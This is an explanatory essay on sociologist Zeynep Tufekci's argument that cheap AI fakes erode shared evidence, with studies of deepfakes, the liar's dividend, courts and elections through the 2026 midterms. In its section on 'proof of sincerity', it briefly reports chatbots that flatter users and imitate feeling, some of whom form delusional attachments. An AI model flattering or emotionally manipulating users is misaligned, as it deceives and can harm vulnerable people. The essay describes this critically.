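# Zeynep Tufekci on AI, deepfakes and the information environment in elections

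## Who is Zeynep Tufekci, and what is her general argument about AI?

Zeynep Tufekci is a Turkish-American sociologist who studies how new technologies affect public life. She is the Henry G. Bryant Professor of Sociology and Public Affairs at Princeton University and an opinion columnist for The New York Times. She grew up in Turkey and worked as a computer programmer before turning to social science. Her first book, *Twitter and Tear Gas* (2017), is about protest movements that organise online. Simonite (2017) wrote in *How the Internet Empowers and Endangers Protest Movements* that such movements can fill the streets in minutes, where organisers once needed months, but that they can also be more fragile than older ones, and that governments have learnt how to fight them.

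Much of Tufekci's recent work is about fakes. A deepfake is video, audio or an image that AI has made or altered so that a person seems to say or do something they did not. A cheap fake is misleading content made without AI, such as a crude edit, a false caption or a fake screenshot. Tufekci thinks deepfakes have so far hurt elections less than many people feared. She worries more that once convincing fakes cost almost nothing to make, people who distrust each other will lose the proof they need to agree on what happened. She came to that view over several years, and the early steps had little to do with AI.

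### From Tahrir Square to generative AI

In August 2018 she published an essay in MIT Technology Review, *How social media took us from Tahrir Square to Donald Trump*. During the Arab Spring of 2011 she had met protesters in Cairo who believed that the internet and the smartphone would bring them victory. Egypt's president, Hosni Mubarak, cut off the network, but this only drew more of the world's attention to Tahrir Square. She wrote that "power always learns," and the generals who replaced Mubarak opened a Facebook page.

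The essay also offers an explanation for why falsehood did so well afterwards. Newspapers, broadcasters and universities had blocked some truth and dissent but also a good deal of misinformation, and the platforms that displaced them made their money by holding people's attention. Reformers must convince the public that change is needed and that there is a reasonable way to achieve it, while authoritarians often need only create enough confusion that nobody trusts anything. Tufekci did not attribute all of this to technology. Russia meddled in American politics through the platforms, she wrote, but it did not create the distrust and weak institutions that made the meddling work.

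Tufekci then wrote two columns for WIRED in 2019. In the February column, which the Berkman Klein Center excerpted in *The Imperfect Truth About Finding Facts In A World Of Fakes* (2019), she argued that people used to have good reason to believe a thing until someone debunked it, but that as realistic fakes go from expensive to cheap, it starts to make sense to assume certain claims are fake until someone verifies them. This change hurts people who have real evidence to show. A summary by the UNC School of Information and Library Science, *The Imperfect Truth About Finding Facts in a World of Fakes*, gives her example of a dissident who risks their life to post a picture of wrongdoing, then faces an endless stream of claims that it is ten years old, from somewhere else, or doctored. She was already looking to cryptographic signatures and blockchain databases as ways to verify such material.

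In the second column, which Boing Boing discussed in *The internet has become a "low-trust society"* (2019) that June, Tufekci borrowed the distinction between high-trust and low-trust societies from social science. People in a high-trust society expect most dealings to work and expect a fair process when they don't, while people in a low-trust society expect to be cheated. According to the passages that DSHR (2019) quoted in *The Web Is A Low-Trust Society*, people adapt to low trust by dealing with relatives and local contacts and putting up with mafia-like enforcers, and they may eventually welcome an authoritarian who promises order. Tufekci thought Apple, Google and Facebook sometimes played the authoritarian's role online. In the extract on Boing Boing, she warned that people barred by mistake by such a company may have little or no recourse.

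In August 2024, Donald Trump claimed that Kamala Harris's campaign had used AI to invent a crowd at a Detroit airport hangar, although news agencies had photographed the crowd. In *A.I. isn't sole problem; it's the disbelief it creates*, Tufekci argued that once an audience has stopped trusting news organisations, a lie doesn't need a high-quality fake to support it. A year later, the television host Chris Cuomo shared a deepfake of Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez denouncing a jeans advertisement on the House floor. Tufekci responded with *The AOC deepfake was terrible. The proposed solution is delusional* (2025). She cited Herbert Simon, a Nobel laureate in economics, who remarked in 1971 that an abundance of information makes attention scarce, and added that easily generated information makes credibility scarce as well.

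By then she was fitting deepfakes into a general theory, which she set out on 2 December 2025 in *Are We Having the Wrong Nightmares About AI?*, a keynote at NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference. The audience was nearly 10,000 people, according to the AI and Society Lab at Princeton (2025), which she leads. She gave a Fulbright lecture in the UK under the same title on 4 June 2026. Only people who attended the conference can watch the keynote recording, according to Ingram, in *Are we having the wrong nightmares about AI?*. The best guides to the keynote are her own abstract, which NeurIPS published, and the lab's executive summary. Two attendees' accounts add examples, though not necessarily in her words: Yin's notes, posted as *Invited talk*, and a synopsis by Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, which Ingram quotes.

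### What happens when a hard thing becomes easy

Tufekci writes in the NeurIPS abstract that technology makes difficult things easy and scarce things abundant. That may well be good in the long run, but institutions had come to treat the difficulty of producing something as evidence about whoever produced it. Once the thing is easy to produce, it no longer provides that evidence, but institutions go on for a while as if it did. Tufekci calls a difficulty that an institution relies on without noticing "load-bearing friction".

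Her standard example is the cover letter, which she discussed in a lecture at MIT in February 2025. The Tech's *Zeynep Tüfekçi reminds us to look past the benchmarks* (2025) has the fullest account. If a letter tailored to one job takes an evening to write, an applicant will write one for a job they badly want but cannot do the same for a hundred employers. The employer can therefore treat a careful letter as a rough sign of interest, even when its contents are forgettable. Economists call this a costly signal.

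With a language model, writing a tailored cover letter takes seconds instead of an evening. Half-interested applicants now send one to each of a hundred employers, and a keen applicant's letter looks like everyone else's, so the letter no longer shows who wants the job. Employers get more applications, learn less from each one, and respond by using their own models to screen them.

Employers still have to choose somebody, so they will fall back on the prestige of an applicant's university or on personal connections, according to Hullman's account of the argument. Yin noted the same prediction. Tufekci described this adaptation in 2019, when she wrote that people in low-trust societies retreat to family and local networks. The argument does not assume that cover letters were a good filter. According to Hullman's synopsis, the old mechanisms had flaws, but breaking a flawed mechanism does not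 by itself produce a better one.

The amount of harm depends on how long the gap lasts. If employers soon settled on something fairer, such as a short paid trial, losing the letter would be a nuisance, or perhaps even a gain. Tufekci argues that such transitions are slow and turbulent. Neither The Tech's report nor her lab's summary cites hiring data, so the example is based on reasoning about incentives.

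### Five mechanisms of proof

Tufekci generalises from the letter to what she calls mechanisms of proof, the signs people use to judge whether something is what it appears to be. Her lab's summary lists five that generative AI is breaking or will break: effort, authenticity, accuracy, sincerity and humanity.

Teachers assign essays to train students to think and argue, not because they need the essays. A finished essay used to be proof of effort, since it showed that the student had done the work. Tufekci told a conference of radiologists the same week as the keynote that "the pain is the point," as Klenske (2025) reported in *Why Everyone is Having the Wrong Nightmares About AI*.

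Proof of authenticity lets a person trust a familiar voice on the telephone. The home page of Princeton's AI and Society Lab, *Are we having the wrong AI nightmares?*, gives the examples of a swindler who clones a voice to take money from somebody's grandmother and a defendant who offers a video as an alibi. Tufekci's argument about video evidence in politics starts from proof of authenticity, which deepfakes directly undermine.

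In the past, a fluent text with proper citations usually came from someone who knew the subject, because it was hard to write one otherwise. Yin's notes give the example of papers written with language models, which all look professional but range from plausible to nonsense. In her Fulbright lecture, Tufekci gave the example of lawyers who have submitted court filings that cite invented cases, according to Fulbright's *Are We Having the Wrong Nightmares about AI?* (2026).

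A chatbot's conversation lacks sincerity because it speaks as "I", flatters, and uses the language of feeling with nobody behind it. Some users believe they have a relationship with the system, and the lab's summary mentions delusional thinking and psychotic breaks among them. The lab expects this to get worse if AI companies adopt the engagement model, in which a business earns more the longer its users stay.

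Proof of humanity is the assurance that a person is there at all. According to Yin, Tufekci used art as the example in the keynote, arguing that its value comes from a vulnerability the artist and the audience share.

The idea of friction fits essays and forged videos, which were once hard to make and are now easy. It fits convincing warmth from a machine less well, because no machine could produce it until a few years ago. People therefore had no filter to lose and no habit of checking.

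Tufekci worries as much about what people might accept as a replacement as about the loss itself. She told the radiologists that some teachers already make students write their essays on camera, and that a society that could trust no image or testimony might ask for the same thing everywhere. She described her nightmare to them as "less Terminator and more Big Brother." At the Fulbright lecture, she raised the possibility of using iris scans to prove that a person is human, which would leave a few companies holding billions of people's biometric records.

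### Artificial Good-Enough Intelligence

None of this requires AI that surpasses people. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that performed on a par with the best American ones, reportedly at a fraction of the cost. After the release, Tufekci wrote in *The dangerous AI nonsense that Trump and Biden fell for* that the turning point that mattered had already come. She called it "Artificial Good-Enough Intelligence", a play on artificial general intelligence (AGI), the industry's term for AI that reaches human level. She meant AI that is fast and cheap, can spread to any number of users, and does many kinds of job acceptably.

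A model can ruin the cover letter as a signal without writing better than a good applicant, because it can write passable letters for everyone at almost no cost. The same goes for deepfakes, since a forger can generate a batch and post only the best. Tufekci also did not think that governments could make the technology scarce again, since some models fit on a USB stick and anyone who has the file can copy it.

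Tufekci supports the point with historical examples, chiefly the car. Early enthusiasts called it a horseless carriage, asked whether it was faster than a horse, and looked forward to less manure in the streets. Comparing one car with one horse did little to help them foresee what was coming. According to her lab's summary, ten thousand cars give their few owners a quicker journey, but ten million get stuck in traffic. Mass ownership also moved people to the suburbs, and hundreds of millions of cars brought resource wars and climate change. She thinks people who score AI against human performance on tests are making the same mistake.

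Tufekci's other comparison is the printing press. The Catholic Church expected it to produce more Latin Bibles and indulgences, the remissions of punishment for sin that the Church sold. Martin Luther and his allies used it to print pamphlets in the vernacular, and Western Christianity split. In her abstract, Tufekci claims that the religious wars that followed caused proportionally more deaths than all other major wars and pandemics since, combined, but she does not say of which population. Yin noted a narrower figure, about a third of the people of Germany. Even those deaths should be attributed to printing with caution, because the Thirty Years' War began more than 150 years after Gutenberg's press and had dynastic as well as religious causes.

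The comparisons show that well-placed people can ask the wrong question about a new machine, but not that Tufekci is asking the right one. She told the MIT audience, "I don't have crystal balls," and reminded the radiologists that her own predictions could fail too. She does have one early success. In 2012 she warned in The New York Times about political campaigns that target voters with personal data. The data director of Barack Obama's campaign dismissed such worries as "malarkey", but far fewer people dismissed them after the 2016 election.

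In December 2025 she also doubted that AI was on the way to AGI. She wrote in her abstract that generative AI is not "a less intelligent human on a chip slowly getting smarter", and she left open whether AGI would ever arrive. She held the same view in 2026, calling AI "a useful toaster" in the Fulbright lecture. In a Times essay of 30 June, excerpted by Simanaitis (2026) in *Dr. Zeynep Tufekci Clarifies A.I.*, she made an exception for coding and other work whose output a machine can check automatically. These are her views of how the technology works, not evidence of what models could do by the end of 2026. Her main argument does not depend on them, because a model that wrote better than every applicant would make cover letters as meaningless as a mediocre model would. In its summary, her lab also accepts that many of the risks people associate with very powerful AI deserve attention.

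At NeurIPS, a man in Tufekci's audience said that he and others were already aware of these concerns about trust and truth, according to an account by Alex Reisner of The Atlantic that Ingram relays. Tufekci answered that she mostly heard people in the field talk about mass unemployment or human extinction. Reisner suspected that both were right, and that many developers work on the tangible problems while public discussion, including the part that prominent developers lead, is about imagined ones.

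## Why does she think shared evidence is breaking down?

When Chris Cuomo shared the deepfake of Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez in August 2025, he complained that she had spoken on the House floor about a jeans advertisement but not about Hamas. Ocasio-Cortez chided him for "reposting Facebook memes and calling it journalism" and told him to use his critical thinking skills, and he deleted the post. Tufekci agreed that Cuomo should have checked the video, which would have been easy because Congress publishes its members' speeches. But she wrote that critical thinking and media literacy are already inadequate for detecting fake videos and "soon will be totally useless" because the technology keeps improving.

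The Cuomo case is a weak example of undetectable fakery. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, pointed out in *The Ongoing Fight to Keep Evidence Intact* (2025) that the video was prominently labeled as AI-generated. Even after Cuomo deleted it, he demanded that Ocasio-Cortez disavow the words. Two weeks earlier, Senator Mike Lee had posted an obviously fake resignation letter from Jerome Powell, the chair of the Federal Reserve. Pfefferkorn concluded that many people who share fakes don't care whether they are fake, as long as the fakes confirm what they already believe. Tufekci makes the same point about voters in her column, and the Cuomo case supports it well, but her claim that video is losing its force as proof needs other evidence.

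### From photographs to video

Tufekci says photographs stopped being definite proof long ago because they were so easy to manipulate, and audio is going the same way. Video remained reliable the longest because it was hard to fake. Courts and newsrooms depended on that difficulty, an example of what her later keynote calls load-bearing friction.

She argues that looking harder at a video doesn't help much, because a forger can also look closely at a batch of clips, with other AI programs to help sort them, and pick the best. The forger can first run any test that viewers learn to apply. If viewers would recognize 95 of every 100 clips from a model as fake, a forger who makes 60 can expect about three to pass, and the public sees only those three.

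People who did not witness an event can be confident about it only if they find a reputable source and verify, Tufekci writes, but they do not agree on which sources are reputable. She doesn't want officials to settle that question. In 2021 Senator Amy Klobuchar proposed a bill that would have let the US health secretary define health misinformation. Tufekci notes that Robert F. Kennedy Jr. would now hold that power if Congress had passed the bill.

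A recent war shows how hard it can be to find a source that everyone accepts. In February 2026 a Tomahawk cruise missile hit an elementary school in Iran and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. CBS News, in *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* (2026), reported that President Trump at first suggested somebody else might have fired it, and that Iran released video as evidence that the missile was American. Viewers who trusted neither government had to trust a third party to examine the video.

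Tufekci connects this to Herbert Simon's point that attention is scarce, and adds that credibility is scarce too. Attention runs out because each item takes up some of a 24-hour day. The loss of credibility is more like what happens to money when forged notes circulate and shopkeepers grow wary of even genuine ones. This hurts honest people who have genuine videos and helps dishonest people whom such videos incriminate.

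### The liar's dividend

In a 2019 law review article, the scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named that gain the liar's dividend, meaning the advantage a person gets by dismissing true evidence as fake. The liar doesn't have to make a deepfake, as long as the audience has heard of good fakes and can't easily rule one out.

Tufekci illustrates the same mechanism with a man caught on camera scratching his neighbour's car with a key. He can say the video is a deepfake, or make his own deepfake showing someone else doing it. Or the original may really be a deepfake, and an innocent man has to disprove it. She does not use the term "liar's dividend" in the column, at least as The San Juan Daily Star reprinted it.

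She chose a neighbour rather than a senator because she expects private people to suffer more, since others will put more effort into correcting a fake when the stakes are higher and the subject is better known. In *Deepfake—And Our Resulting Loss of Attention and Credibility*, Simanaitis quotes her example of a quick correction. In May 2023 an AI-generated image of an explosion near the Pentagon spread on Twitter as breaking news. The local fire department soon posted that there was no fire, and the stock market recovered within minutes from a fall in the S&P 500 that Tufekci says was an estimated $500 billion.

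That figure looks too high. The companies in the index were worth roughly $35 trillion at the time, so a $500 billion loss would have meant a drop of about 1.4%. News reports that day described a dip of about 0.3%, or roughly $100 billion. The example still supports her point, because a fire department could refute the image with one post, while nobody has that sort of authority over what happened in a driveway.

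Private people have become easier to fake. Hany Farid, who studies digital forensics at Berkeley, told Science Friday, in *Deepfakes Are Everywhere. What Can We Do?* (2026), that ten years ago only celebrities had enough pictures online to be at risk. Now a forger needs only one image and ten seconds of someone's voice. Much of the harm he described comes from sexual images of women and girls, which can humiliate a victim even when everyone knows they are fake. This harm supports Tufekci's view of who suffers, but it isn't caused by a breakdown in shared evidence.

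Courts are a better test, and so far they have coped better than she feared. Pfefferkorn found that several defendants, in cases from Washington to California, had tried and failed to discredit incriminating videos as possible deepfakes. One attempt came from the lawyer for Guy Reffitt, whom prosecutors charged with bringing a handgun to the Capitol on January 6, according to the Wikipedia article *Liar's dividend*. Attempts to pass off deepfakes as evidence also seemed rare and easy to expose. In May 2025 the committee that advises on the federal rules of evidence decided they did not need changing yet, though it drafted a new rule to keep in reserve. In 2026 Pfefferkorn still thought courts had the tools they needed, according to Starling Lab (2026).

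The fakes that judges have caught may not be typical of future ones. Heaton, Cleary and Navin, in *AI-generated evidence is a threat to public trust in the courts*, describe a California case, Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield, in which the plaintiffs submitted a deepfake of a witness. The judge noticed a nearly motionless face, strange cuts and repeated mannerisms, but a more careful forger would not have submitted a clip with those flaws.

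Falsely claiming that evidence is a deepfake can also help a party even if the judge doesn't believe it. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026), which concerns the International Criminal Court, argues that such a claim may delay a trial or force the other side into a costly dispute between experts. A prosecutor can afford that, but someone with a scratched car probably can't, because the expert would charge more than the repair. Genuine evidence may also have to meet a higher standard. According to FindLaw, New York's highest court found that a party had not laid an adequate foundation for video clips whose original feed was unavailable, and the court cited the prevalence of deepfakes. That is close to the default of disbelief that Tufekci predicted in 2019.

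### Do politicians gain by crying "fake"?

Politicians called recordings fake before deepfakes were convincing. In 2017 Jim Fouts, an American mayor, dismissed recordings of his derogatory remarks as "phony, engineered tapes", although experts had confirmed they were authentic. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) cites his case and reports the first experiments on whether such denials work.

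They ran five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learnt about a real scandal in which one of four politicians, two from each party, had said something insensitive or embarrassing. Most read about it, but in two of the experiments some participants watched the video instead. In four of the experiments, participants then saw either no response from the politician or an invented statement calling the story fake. In one version of the statement, the politician stressed that nobody can know what is true amid so much misinformation. In another, the politician blamed opponents and rallied supporters.

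Both versions increased support for the politician when participants had read about the scandal. Stressing uncertainty raised support by 0.17 standard deviations on average and blaming opponents raised it by 0.21, which political psychologists would call a small to medium effect. Voters from the other party also became less opposed to the politician. In the first experiment, the share of people who said they would not support the politician fell from 44% to between 32% and 34%.

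When participants had watched the video, calling it fake did not significantly raise support in three of the four comparisons. In the fourth, from November 2022, blaming opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations. Growing awareness may explain the change, since the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% to 8% between the two video experiments. The later experiment also took place just after the midterm elections, when partisan feeling was high. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno warned in *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes* (2024) that such claims might become more effective as people learn more about the technology.

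These results fit only part of Tufekci's argument. False claims of misinformation worked best against written reports, where AI hardly matters. In the one experiment that compared them, claiming misinformation did not work significantly better than a plain denial, and Schiff and colleagues accept that liars may gain no more today than they did in the past. Falsely claiming misinformation also did not reduce trust in the media compared with staying silent, although only 23% to 33% of people in the control groups trusted the media to begin with.

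All five experiments predate the video generators that anyone can now use. In *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) report an early 2024 experiment on the same question. They showed 182 people in Germany a genuine clip of one of two American state politicians slurring a speech, along with a claim that the politician was drunk. Participants then read either an apology or a false statement that the video was a deepfake. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, the two politicians scored 4.39 and 4.07 when they lied, and 2.97 and 3.01 when they apologised. The lie also made people more inclined to think the video was fake.

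This evidence is weaker than it looks. The experiment had no group in which the politician stayed silent, so the gap might come from apologies hurting politicians rather than lies helping them. In Grohmann and colleagues' analysis, belief that the video was fake accounts for only about a sixth of the gap, which supports this explanation. Most of the participants were students, and none could vote for the politicians. A better test would repeat the original comparison between text and video, with silence as the control, on people who have grown used to AI video.

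Other experiments suggest that video can still persuade people, but that partisans may dismiss real footage even when no politician has called it fake. *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (Dan, 2025) found in an experiment with 2,085 participants that fake scandal videos substantially damaged a politician's reputation, while fake texts did not. *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* (Barari, Lucas and Munger, 2025) found no such advantage for video over text or audio. It also found that people often mistook authentic videos for deepfakes when the videos showed a leading politician of their own party in a scandal.

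Outside the laboratory, people can also reply to a claim that a recording is fake. In July 2023 the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol posted a statement claiming that his opponents had used AI to fabricate a recording, since samples of his voice were easy to find. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) analyses the replies. Distrust was common, and one person told Ardol he was too unimportant for anyone to fake.

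### Can people tell, and does training help?

People do somewhat better than chance at telling real video from fake. In *Sure Enough to Share?*, Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested 973 American adults in November 2025 on everyday scenes, half of them real and half made with Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney. Participants were right 62.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025) had designers make several candidates for each fake clip and keep the best, which is what Tufekci expects a forger to do. Their 87 viewers spotted 79% of the fakes that a model had animated from a still image, but only 43% of those that Veo 3 had made from a written prompt.

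Mistakes about real footage matter at least as much to her argument. The same viewers mistook 36% of the genuine clips for AI, including more than half of the genuine nature footage. In *Reality Perception Gap* (2026), 212 undergraduates and 13 specialists recognised 44.5% of AI-manipulated clips and 66.9% of real ones. Reviewers did better with crisis footage in *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026). They correctly judged 60.3% of the generated videos and 71.9% of the real ones, even though "uncertain" counted as a wrong answer. If people take a quarter or a third of real clips for fakes without any prompting, a liar who dismisses real footage as fake will find many viewers who already doubt it.

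These tests do overstate how suspicious people are in everyday life, because they ask people to look for fakes. They also remove most of the context. Sarfraz and colleagues and Xue and colleagues both played their clips without sound, and participants could not look up who had posted a clip or whether a news agency had footage of the same scene.

People also judge their own ability to spot deepfakes poorly. Participants in the study by Xue and colleagues guessed their own scores fairly accurately on average, but ranked themselves almost 13 percentile points too high relative to others. Those who were more certain than their accuracy justified were also more willing to share the videos, and those who rated their own AI literacy highly tended to be more overconfident. In Utah Valley University's *Impact of AI-Generated Media on Election Security Phase II* (2026), people who said they were extremely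 familiar with deepfakes identified them no better than people who said they were not familiar at all (41% versus 42%).

Training can still help people spot fake images. Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to one of five short lessons or to no lesson. One lesson listed common faults in AI images, another illustrated them, and another was a game in which players had 30 seconds to click on each fault. The lessons improved people's ability to spot fake images by up to 13 percentage points without making them more suspicious of real ones. This contradicts the claim that training was already useless in 2025.

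It does not contradict her forecast, because the lessons taught people to look for glitches that Tufekci said were becoming rarer, namely merged fingers, glossy skin, garbled lettering and wrong reflections. The examples came from DALL-E 3, an image generator from 2023. In January 2026 Farid told Science Friday that people in his laboratory's tests did no better than chance on still images and only a little better than chance on video. He expected the advantage on video to be gone within six months.

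Warnings can also spread doubt. Lenz, a fact-checking site, quotes a March 2026 MIT Media Lab study in which people who watched realistic AI videos, clearly disclosed as AI, afterwards doubted other videos more and felt less confident in their own judgments.

Tufekci is probably right that teaching people to look for glitches won't work for long. But media literacy also includes checking who published a claim and whether anyone independent confirms it, which remains useful as fakes improve. Cuomo could have avoided his mistake by reading the label or looking up the speech. Tufekci herself tells people to find a reputable source and verify. Her dismissal of media literacy is therefore too broad, although checking takes time and works only where a trustworthy record exists.

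### Did people ever trust the picture itself?

In *Pyrite or Panic?*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Gavin Wilde (2025) accepts that deepfakes have become easier to make and harder to tell from genuine recordings, and he looks to institutions rather than digital tools for a remedy. In Sherman, Wilde and Patja's *Rethinking Deepfake Response with Gavin Wilde* (2025), he sets deepfakes within a long history of audiovisual fakery. The philosopher Joshua Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse*, argues similarly that recordings have always depended on social norms about how people make and use them, and that photographers manipulated images long before AI.

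On this view, readers believed a newspaper photograph because they expected the paper to check its pictures and to suffer if it printed a forgery, not because the photograph proved anything by itself. Easily made fakes would therefore do limited damage as long as readers still trusted the paper.

Tufekci could accept most of that and still be worried, because her complaint is that people no longer trust the same institutions. An essay in Tech Policy Press makes this objection directly, arguing that the institutions that ought to serve as a backstop are themselves eroding, and that a certificate of authenticity won't convince someone who distrusts its issuer.

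Recordings also helped keep institutions honest. The philosopher Regina Rini, in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, argues that people can reasonably trust one another's testimony partly because a recording might contradict it. A police force that knows bystanders are filming has a reason to describe an arrest accurately. If it can dismiss the footage as AI-generated, it has less reason to be accurate, and the public has less reason to believe its account. Wilde's remedy therefore relies on institutions that may become less reliable as recordings lose credibility.

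Strengthening institutions could also give them too much power over evidence. Tufekci fears that the government could install ever more cameras and write rules on provenance and chain of custody (the record of who has held a piece of evidence) so that courts accept only the government's videos.

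## Did deepfakes damage elections as much as feared?

In the column she wrote after Chris Cuomo's mistake in August 2025, Tufekci called elections the one arena where deepfakes had proved less damaging than many people feared. She thought this was because many people will believe the worst about politicians they dislike, not because critical thinking had protected anyone. Crude Photoshops, obviously fake news sites and "the stupidest so-called screenshots" are enough to persuade them. If people mainly want their "tribal hunches" confirmed, a more realistic fake makes little difference.

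That column is her clearest statement on deepfakes and elections. She published it nine months after the 2024 presidential election, so she was explaining the result in hindsight. Part of the explanation predates the vote, since she made a similar point in her August 2024 column on Trump's claim about the Detroit crowd.

### What happened in 2024

In January 2024 the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation the most severe short-term global risk, and warned that AI was amplifying them. The same month, voters in New Hampshire received a robocall in which an AI clone of Joe Biden's voice told them to skip the presidential primary and save their votes for November. The call had limited impact, according to The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026).

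Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that the robocall needed AI. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, they point out that it played a fixed recording, which a voice impersonator could have made about as easily. To work, it also had to convince people that the president was phoning them personally to ask them not to vote. The Federal Communications Commission fined the perpetrator $6 million under rules that apply to robocalls whether or not they use AI.

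Kapoor and Narayanan reviewed every case in a WIRED database of known uses of AI to make political content during elections worldwide in 2024. They classed a case as deceptive if someone intended viewers to believe something false, such as that a candidate had said something he hadn't. Of the 78 cases, 39 were deceptive, including four financial scams that used deepfakes of politicians. The others included parodies, chatbot errors and campaigns' open use of AI. For example, a California candidate with laryngitis typed messages to voters, and a clone of his voice read them aloud.

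For each deceptive case, the two estimated that hiring a Photoshop expert, video editor or voice actor to make something similar would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. Many people made misleading content without AI. The News Literacy Project, which documented misinformation about the American election, found cheap fakes seven times as often as AI-generated content. In India, somebody cut the word "not" from a speech by the opposition politician Rahul Gandhi, so that he seemed to predict his opponent's victory.

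This supports Tufekci's claim that crude methods suffice, though a few hundred dollars is the price of one item. A presidential campaign could easily afford that, but most individuals couldn't afford to make fifty versions. The sample is also small. The database behind Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* and three similar ones each held fewer than 100 examples a few months before the presidential election. A wider collection at Purdue University had almost 500, but even that was far from representative. No such database can include fakes that nobody has recognised.

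American campaigns also made little use of AI in 2024. Only a handful of candidates were using it by that August, according to interviews with 23 technology companies and seven campaigns in The Star's *The year of the AI election that wasn’t* (2024). Campaigns' own polls had found that voters were nervous about AI, and three of the companies said campaigns would buy their products only if the public never found out. Such limited use could partly explain the lack of damage in 2024.

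### Demand for falsehood, or the limits of persuasion?

Tufekci argues that deepfakes add little because partisans want falsehoods that suit their side and already get them from crude fakes. Kapoor and Narayanan argue the same, and think it applies best to close, polarised races in which both parties are already good at reaching voters.

Another explanation is that very little of what a campaign shows people changes their vote. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, also published by the Knight Institute, draw on research into ordinary campaigning. One analysis of 40 field experiments found that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on whom Americans chose in general elections. In a later experiment, showing 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political ads each over eight months had minimal effect. Another team removed political ads from people's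 Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election and found no effect on turnout or on opinions of the candidates. Someone making deepfakes probably won't do much better than professionals with large budgets.

A fake also has to reach people, which Simon and Altay consider the main bottleneck. AI makes content easier to produce, but voters have no more time to look at it. Most people get their political news from a few sources they know, and those sources would lose their audience if a competitor caught them using AI to mislead.

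Simon and Altay also accept the argument from demand, but they think better of voters than Tufekci does. They cite an analysis of studies with more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries, which found that people are good at spotting false news and are more likely to doubt true news than to believe false news. If Tufekci is right, crude falsehoods may have been damaging elections all along, and deepfakes did not make things much worse. But if deepfakes did little damage because voters are hard to persuade, crude falsehoods did not change many votes either.

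If Tufekci's explanation is right, better fakes should change little among committed partisans. They could matter more to voters who have no hunch to confirm, such as undecided voters or people choosing between two strangers in a primary, because these voters have more reason to care whether a video looks real. The limits of persuasion should protect a general election even from perfect fakes, since genuine ads barely move undecided voters. On that account, the danger grows when forgers find a better way to reach people. Simon and Altay accept that AI content could have a stronger effect where little other information is available, but they see no clear reason why it would outperform other content even there.

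Some experiments suggest that realism matters more than Tufekci allows. In Dan's 2025 experiment, fake scandal videos did damage that fake texts did not. A Utah Valley University study found that deepfakes swayed opinion as effectively as real media, according to KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media*. But if real political ads have an average effect near zero, a deepfake could match real media and still persuade few people. The advertising research may underestimate what a good fake could do, however, because an invented scandal differs from an ordinary ad. An effect too small for an experiment to detect could also decide a very close race.

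Partisan demand does not explain every kind of fake. The Biden robocall was aimed at people who might vote for Biden, and they did not want to be told to stay at home. During Ireland's presidential election in 2025, a deepfake showed the candidate Catherine Connolly announcing her withdrawal. *Hungary's 2026 election*, from the European Digital Media Observatory, says that the video caused significant confusion, but Connolly won. A fake like that works only if it convinces people who would rather it were false, so realism matters a great deal. A quick correction protects the candidate, and Tufekci expects prominent people to get one.

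EDMO is less reassuring about Slovakia, where it says audio deepfakes might have shifted voters towards the Smer party in the last parliamentary election.

### AI advertising in the 2026 midterms

By 2026 American campaigns had lost much of their reluctance to use AI. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, began publishing a count of ads made or enhanced with AI. Its staff followed news reports, searched for ads with an AI disclaimer and looked for signs of AI in the ads they were already tracking.

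| Count published | AI ads identified | Estimated spending |
|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | 33 | about $20 million |
| September 2026 | 164 | just under $80 million |
| October 2026 | 220 | over $137 million |

The Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) gives the first two counts. *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026), an explainer by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, gives the October count and the project's figure of $50,000 for the 2024 election cycle. The project introduced the count in May, so it may have missed more ads in 2024 than in 2026, but missed ads could hardly explain a gap of more than two thousandfold.

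AI ads were still a small part of the campaign. In May they made up about 1% of the nearly $2 billion that the Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) reported for congressional and gubernatorial races. All political ad spending had reached almost $3 billion by 9 August, according to the project's *In House, Dems focus more on cost of living*, so the $80 million in the September count was less than 3% of the total. The project's *2026 Elections* (2026) put spending on the Texas Senate race alone at over $112 million in less than three weeks of September.

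Republican candidates and groups sponsored 80% of the AI ads in the September count, and 69% of the ads had no AI disclaimer. Republicans used AI to show their opponents beside polarising Democrats such as Hillary Clinton and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026). Republicans were also targets, including in one ad that could have made its point with Photoshop instead of AI. In the ad, as Xinhua describes it, a Republican candidate for governor embraces Clinton beneath the slogan "Clinton Lover. Trump Hater."

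The count covers any ad made or enhanced with AI, so it doesn't measure deepfakes or deception specifically. By October, sponsors had spent an average of more than $600,000 on each AI ad, so campaigning was still expensive even though production was cheap. This fits Simon and Altay's view that attention is the bottleneck.

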